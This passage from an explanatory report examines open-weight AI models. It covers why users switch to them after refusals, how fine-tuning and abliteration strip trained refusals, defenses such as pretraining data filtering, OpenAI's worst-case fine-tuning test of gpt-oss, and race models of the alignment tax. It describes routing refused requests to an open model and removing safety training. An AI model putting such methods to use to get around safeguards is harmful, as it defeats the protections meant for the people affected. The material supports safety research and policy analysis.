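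The open model is often cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimates $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. If a user with tasks worth $100 each saved that $9.05 difference on every task, the threshold in the original example would fall from 11% to about 1%.

These calculations leave out two things that reduce switching. First, open models also refuse some requests. If the open model refused 6.6%, as Llama-3.3-70B did in the cyber defense study, the threshold would rise from 11% to 17%. Second, users can combine the models, sending each task to the hosted one first and to the open one only after a refusal. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, the hosted model alone completes 79 tasks in 100, the open model alone completes 80, and the combination completes about 89. Anyone who can set this up has little reason to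 leave the hosted model altogether unless price matters more. But this setup also defeats the provider's safeguards, because the requests they block go to the open model.

### Three months behind, or six

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the latest general measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index that scores old and new models on the same scale, and dates each open model's lag from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

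The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and the 29 days since then bring it to 93. A gap measured this way grows every day until a better open model comes out, so two estimates can differ partly because they were made at different times.

It's not clear that the general gap is shrinking. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The later gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

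The lag is longer for hacking. AISI estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the longer end of AISI's range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since July. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5, and the two models did about equally well in attacks on three simulated networks.

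The answer also depends on the tests. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using the same benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed.

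A lag in months doesn't translate directly into the success rates used above. Hosted and open models may do almost equally well at sorting customer complaints, so a few refusals or a small saving could make a user switch. On a task that only the newest models can usually do, a hosted model might succeed 50% of the time and an open one 20%. The hosted model would then have to refuse more than 60% of requests for the open one to succeed more often.

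All these comparisons use closed models that are on the market or that testers could reach, but some users may not have access to them. The House committees note that GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks has been compared to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. For that work, an open-weight model might therefore be the most capable one available to a security researcher without trusted access.

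### Who has switched, and why

The House committees' report followed a seven-month investigation by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, though much of that use is hard to track. They looked closely at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

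IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

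Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures can miss even heavy use. As another indication of scale, Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March. The House investigation shows that adoption has reached large companies, but it covers only three firms that the committees picked, so it can't show how common adoption is.

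The chairs concluded that cost, customization and performance close to the best American models were driving adoption. Companies give similar reasons. In Fortune (2026), DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, is quoted saying a Moonshot model was "better quality" and cheaper. Summarizing support calls is also unlikely to trigger a filter for weapons or hacking.

Safeguards also explain little of the price difference. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $9.05 less for GLM-5.2. If classifiers add about 1% to the cost of running a model, as Anthropic's newer ones do, they account for at most 15 cents of the Opus price. Most companies that adopt open-weight models are therefore probably not trying to escape safeguards, even though they leave the provider's classifiers behind when they switch.

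Some users do leave because of restrictions, as Hugging Face did during its break-in. When the House Select Committee on China announced its inquiry into DoorDash, it worried that companies and cyber defenders would have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and Chinese ones. Others may worry about losing access altogether. Lambert (2026) writes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai launched that model while the industry was still reacting to the US government's restriction on Claude Fable 5. A company with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that a provider or government will switch it off.

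Companies that switch to open-weight models to save money still help pay for hosting services and software that fraudsters can use. They may also be slow to return, even if hosted models start refusing less. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

### The case for open weights

Many benefits of open-weight release are unrelated to avoiding safeguards. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records there. It can also use the same version for years, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues add that people can adapt open models to languages and jobs that large companies neglect, without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model.

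Open-weight release also benefits independent researchers. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Outsiders can also look for flaws that the developer missed or did not want to publicize.

These are strong arguments for releasing models that can't do serious harm, and most of the benefits don't require the most capable model. A model that summarizes medical notes, for example, doesn't need to be able to hack a bank. The dispute is mainly about the most capable models, where the usual arguments are about defense and power.

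Moonshot argues that open models help defenders by letting more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

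Work by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on at least one kind of attack. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user with the same model would still have to wait for the update.

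There is also some evidence of real attacks. The House committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of criminal use than the Hugging Face incident, where the attack came from OpenAI's own test, but it doesn't prove that the break-ins would have failed without an open model.

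Moonshot's argument is more convincing for old software that nobody has attacked yet, because its owners may have time to find and fix flaws. The lag between closed and open models helps them do this. AISI treats it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Open release also takes some power away from the providers of hosted models, but hardware limits this effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which would take 1.5 terabytes of memory to store at half a byte each, far more than a home computer has. For now, control over a model of that size passes mainly to companies with large servers, though this is still much less concentrated than control by a single provider. Epoch AI found in 2025 that smaller models able to run on consumer hardware caught up with frontier models within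 a year or less.

Supporters of a release can also argue that it adds little danger because similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk and warn that small increases can accumulate. For example, if ten successive releases each raised the risk of some harm by 5%, the total increase would be 63%.

### What developers test before release

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence that the model is safe. A proper test must examine what people could turn it into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. This comes closer to measuring the real risk, though someone with better data or methods might produce a more dangerous version than OpenAI did.

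Moonshot's published comparison also measures hacking ability, not compliance with hacking requests. It shows how much ability the filtering removed, but not how much work it would take to train it back in.

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 helped develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but it seemed harder to trick than some other Chinese open-weight models.

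Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that reason for a delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor, still concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model came "without meaningful safeguards".

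Government institutes do some of the testing that developers don't publish, but this testing is most useful before release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so the company could still have changed its plans. UK AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, about a month after that model's weights came out, which was too late to affect the release.

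## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and how far it can be resisted

Trained refusals are the main safeguard that stays in a model after someone downloads it, because classifiers and monitoring remain on the developer's servers. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can make the model stop refusing while it keeps nearly everything else it has learned.

### A thin layer over what the model knows

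A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about a poison still has the relevant knowledge of chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that described such a change as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

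Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly removed trained refusals at very low cost, and have found that fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens them by accident.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how far nine kinds of tampering could undo safety training in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. Attacks pushed every model above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

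The 90% condition matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without that condition, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. It readily answered harmful requests, but its answers may not have been very useful.

More careful fine-tuning can remove safety training with very little loss of capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, but it kept its scores on tests such as doctoral-level science questions.

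### One person pays and many benefit

The developer pays for staff, data and repeated testing to teach a model what to refuse. Someone who wants to remove the refusals doesn't have to repeat any of that work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a fine-tuning attack with thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

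Most people who use a model stripped of its safety training don't pay even the cost of fine-tuning, because they can download a model that somebody else has already stripped. If one person spends $100 on the fine-tuning and 1,000 people download the result, the cost averages 10 cents per download.

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

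At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for about half of the copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models are still circulating.

Production of models stripped of their safety training has also sped up, from an average of about 89 originals a month to about 338 after software that automated the work became available in late 2025. With that software, people no longer needed to understand how a model works to remove its safety training.

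These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. 10a Labs also counted repositories, not downloads, so its figures can't show how many people use stripped models. For comparison, Casper and colleagues report that the original gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A few widely used models could easily matter more than thousands that hardly anyone downloads.

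About 41% of the entries for stripped models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a laptop but are much less capable than the best open-weight models. Stripping is also often incomplete. In an earlier survey of 8,608 stripped models (Sokhansanj 2025, cited by 10a Labs), the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended models stripped of their safety training. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as projects for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group overall.

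### What else changes when the refusals go

People who remove a model's refusals usually want it to keep following instructions and telling them the truth. Removing refusals doesn't have to affect either, but it can change the model's behavior in ways they didn't intend.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Google model and an Alibaba model with versions whose safety training the same person had removed by editing their parameters. Each of the four versions made 5,400 predictions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall, using identical briefings. None of them refused the task, so any difference between an original and its edited version had to be a side effect of the editing.

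The stripped versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's, but were no better at forecasting. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions. For Alibaba's model, such words fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words, and its stated confidence rose. The stated confidence of Google's model fell slightly. Both stripped versions still followed the required format.

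This is not a direct test of honesty, since a model can express less doubt without lying. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and covers only two models. Fafuła predicted the rise in optimism before the experiment but chose the list of doubt words after it. An earlier pilot produced a striking result that disappeared once the compared models were prepared in the same way.

Still, the result on optimism is a reason for caution. Someone who removes a model's safety training to avoid false refusals could get worse advice on subjects the model would never have refused to discuss. They probably wouldn't notice, because each answer would still look reasonable.

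### Training meant to resist removal

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove. One method simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the model to reduce their effect. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to deal with harmful material.

Developers of defenses against hostile fine-tuning have often reported that their models withstand thousands of examples. When other researchers repeated the tests, even the best results were much worse. Casper and colleagues put the limit at several hundred training steps. Defenses that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

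Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off between protection and capability. TAR, a method that trains against simulated attacks, lowered one Llama model's worst harmfulness score modestly, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

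They then applied each of seven defenses to three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defenses reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would give, and the models' safety training was still easy to remove.

The original tests and the repeats differ partly because an attacker can keep trying, while the developer has to settle on one defense before release. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5%.

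These defenses may be more useful against accidents. In a much weaker attack, with few harmful examples and little training, one carefully tuned defense reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a business adapt a model to its own documents without weakening its refusals, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to remove them.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it and fine-tuning has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a filter with two stages:

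1. A program searched every document for terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 texts on the subject. More than 90% of documents had too few of these terms to need further checking and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8.4% of pretraining documents. The full filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the unwanted subject and left their scores on general tests about the same.

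The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

But 10,000 steps cost very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs $50. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At $4 an hour per chip, that is about $11,500, more than 200 times the cost of the attack.

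The $50 cost applies only if the attacker already has suitable data, and getting that data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But anyone who assembles it can share it, so that the next attacker doesn't have to pay for it.

In some fields, the data that developers filter out is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and left out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. Developers usually release models of this kind with open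 weights, so filtering may give the least protection where the missing data is easiest to find.

### Making the knowledge harder to relearn

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. This gives a better balance between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest, and it works better as models get larger.

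Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and use some of the removed documents to train the model against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that increased its errors on medical text. In its simplest form, that step is

new θ = θ + cη∇L(θ)

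where θ is the model's parameters, L is its prediction error on the medical text, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, η is the usual step size and c sets the strength of the suppression.

The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. It compares filtering alone with filtering followed by unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, and with filtering plus suppression during pretraining.

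| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did in the largest model, and about three times harder in the smallest. General performance hardly changed, though the models got somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine. If the advantage kept growing with size, it could become a serious obstacle in a frontier model, but the largest model tested was hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

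The absolute numbers are much less encouraging, because two million tokens is a tiny amount of training. Filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The tests were very different, though. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues gave larger models questions on a narrower subject. A claim that a filter withstands a certain amount of training therefore means little without the details of the test.

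### Missing facts and general skills

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of an unusual laboratory method if its training data doesn't include them. Harmful behavior that relies on common skills is much harder to prevent this way. For example, writing a persuasive scam takes the same skill as writing a persuasive sales letter, so a developer can't remove the first ability without damaging the second.

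Filtering kept O'Brien and colleagues' models ignorant of specialized biology, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these results only appear to conflict, because being toxic or complying with a harmful request takes no specialized knowledge.

Hacking falls somewhere in between, because it requires some specialized facts but also skills that customers want, such as programming, patience and finding mistakes in code. Moonshot's filtered Kimi model, for example, kept most of its hacking ability. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive work.

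A model can also use facts it never learned if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer with each question, the models did well on the subject that had been filtered from their training data. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This danger is limited because a person who can find the right passage could often read it without a model's help, but it may grow as models get better at searching for information themselves.

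Providers of hosted models could make use of the same weakness by giving approved users access to a database of the missing material. Researchers are also trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. A developer could then keep the full model for trusted users and release a version without those parameters.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer measuring how dangerous its model could become if someone modified it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training systems and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

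On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts' baseline, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. Testing only the released model would have missed nearly all of this risk.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Training for hacking made little difference. The original model hadn't refused the hacking tests, and it failed mostly through general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*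 (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field.

The test also provides some evidence on weak filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related material in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. Halving the data seems to be much less effective than removing nearly all of it.

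Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better, for example by training the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their modified model with unmodified versions of other companies' open-weight models, which understated what those models could do. The comparison matters because OpenAI justified the release partly by pointing out that similar open models already existed.

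The reassuring result applies only to a model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are now much better at hacking, so a similar test today could give a more worrying result.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. Developers have little commercial reason to run this test. It costs money, and a bad result could force a company to delay or cancel a release, while a rival that skips the test avoids both the expense and that risk.

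### When the provider does the fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. The provider can then screen the training data, mix in examples that help the model keep refusing harmful requests, and test or repair the model afterwards. It can also keep running its usual classifiers on the model's answers.

Screening fine-tuning data isn't enough by itself. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design training data that gets past a provider's checks and still produces harmful behavior. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem. Stricter screening would also burden honest customers, such as a security company whose malware collection could look very much like a criminal's.

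Hosted fine-tuning can also serve as a trial before open release. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers give people partial access first and watch for unexpected uses. During the trial, a developer may leave the training data unrestricted to see what people would do with the weights. If customers turn the model into something dangerous, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

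## How competitors that spend less on safety gain, and when they do not

A developer can avoid much of the alignment tax by spending less on safety than its rivals. It can use the savings to launch sooner, charge less or build a more capable model. Whether this benefits the developer depends on what its rivals do and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

### A game between two developers

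Suppose two developers each choose whether to pay for safety or skip it. The table shows what each would earn, in arbitrary units, with the first developer's earnings listed first.

| | Second pays | Second skips |
|---|---|---|
| First pays | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| First skips | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If its rival pays the alignment tax, a developer earns 7 by skipping it and 5 by paying it. If its rival skips the tax, the developer earns 3 by skipping it and 2 by paying it. Both developers therefore skip the tax and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had paid it.

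Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to a 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone.

Suppose a developer that skips suffers a private loss, such as damages in court, lost customers or the cost of its own accidents. If the loss is 2.5, skipping earns 4.5 when the rival pays and 0.5 when the rival skips, while paying still earns 5 and 2. Any private loss above 2 makes paying the better choice whatever the rival does.

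If the loss is smaller, at 1.5 units, a developer still gains half a unit by not spending on safety if its rival does, but loses half a unit if neither does. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which one developer spends on safety and the other doesn't.

A loss of 2 is already large, at 40% of what each developer earns when both pay for safety. If skipping safety work leads to an accident only one time in ten, the accident has to cost the developer more than 20, or four times those earnings, to deter it. A company that would go bankrupt before covering that loss doesn't bear all of it, so the threat of a very large accident may not be enough to deter it.

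### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers can also cut back on safety by degrees. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

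A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

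s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team could win only by cutting its own safety so far that it would rather lose.

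The table uses these formulas to work out the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

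Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster instead of raising it when capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In the model, a lower alignment tax would also reduce the chance of disaster. If safety slowed a team down half as much, the winner would be the team with the highest c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams with an enmity of 1 and no information, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

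Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so these percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, only the winner's AI matters and safety never attracts customers, so it describes a race for one decisive AI better than it describes companies selling subscriptions.

### When cooperation holds

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, were less pessimistic in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They pointed out that being first isn't always an advantage, because a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about its customers and the law. A developer that loses little by arriving second has less reason to cut safety for speed.

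They identify five things that make cooperation more likely in a race. The first is trust, a developer's confidence that its rival will also pay the tax. The other four correspond to changes in the payoffs of the two-developer game: a higher reward when both pay (raising the 5), a smaller penalty for paying alone (raising the 2), a smaller reward for skipping alone (lowering the 7), and a worse result when both skip (lowering the 3). Trust isn't enough with the original payoffs, because a developer earns more by skipping even when it is certain that its rival will pay.

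Trust is more useful when the same companies compete repeatedly. Suppose each developer spends on safety until the other skips it, and then skips it for good. A developer that skips first gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. If future earnings count as much as present ones, spending on safety is better as long as each round has more than a 50% chance of being followed by another. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if one round decides everything, or if a developer can't tell whether its rival has skipped.

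This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are. Developers who want to cooperate need to know how much their rivals do for safety, but public test rankings mostly provide information about capabilities.

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they generally don't compete by dropping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is because regulation, lawsuits and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and regulators may lack the necessary expertise.

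Companies can also regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators have an industry body that inspects their plants, and people generally consider it more successful than a similar program for chemical companies. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

### A disaster that everyone shares

The risk of a shared disaster gives a developer reason to pay the alignment tax only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pay too. In the two-developer game, suppose both developers lose 3 if either one skips. If the rival pays, a developer now earns 5 by paying and 4 by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets −1 by paying and 0 by skipping, because paying doesn't prevent the disaster. Each developer therefore does best by matching its rival, and should pay only if it thinks the rival is more than 50%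 likely to pay. If the shared loss were 11, that threshold would fall to 10%.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion: the size of the disaster makes no difference. In his model, two developers are close to deploying an AI worth V. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise each developer loses D. The first to deploy (the leader) pays a cost I, and the other (the follower) gets a share S of the AI's value. Their expected payoffs are

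leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers to lead when the first amount is larger. Both contain the same loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, and the developer deploys once

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

For example, if π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and S is 0, a developer will deploy once V passes 12.5, although it doesn't expect to break even until V reaches 37.5. If V is 20, the expected payoff is −14 for leading and −20 for following. Raising D to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 262.5 but leaves the deployment point at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two points the "suicide region".

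The loss cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous AI now. If a developer's restraint led its rival to wait as well, both could use the time to make the AI safer, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's developers are already racing, so the main disagreement is over whether one developer's restraint can still change what another does.

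The loss also matters if a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, but in that case the loss encourages racing. In the example, a developer that believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% gains an extra 10 by going first. That covers the whole cost I, so the developer would deploy however little the AI was worth. Developers who sincerely believe they are more careful than their rivals can therefore make a race worse, especially if both believe it.

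Tan suggests requiring the leader to deposit money that it loses if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification, or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a private penalty of 200 for an unsafe AI, or a follower's share of 40%, would delay deployment until the expected benefit covered both developers' expected losses. The penalty is twice D, so no company could afford it for a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

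The assumption that the follower gets almost nothing is hard to apply to today's market, where several companies sell similar AI models released a few months apart. In the model, the rush to deploy disappears when S is 0.5. Tan's argument is more worrying if an AI would give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else.

### Less restricted rivals

Actual cases are much harder to interpret than these models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports an early example in which Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators with fewer restrictions than OpenAI's DALL·E 2, gained more users. He called this "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. He also argued that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily.

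The argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, warned that the United States was "tying itself in knots" over AI policy. He also attacked the companies' own restrictions, complaining that "woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness" (Nusca, *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*, 2026).

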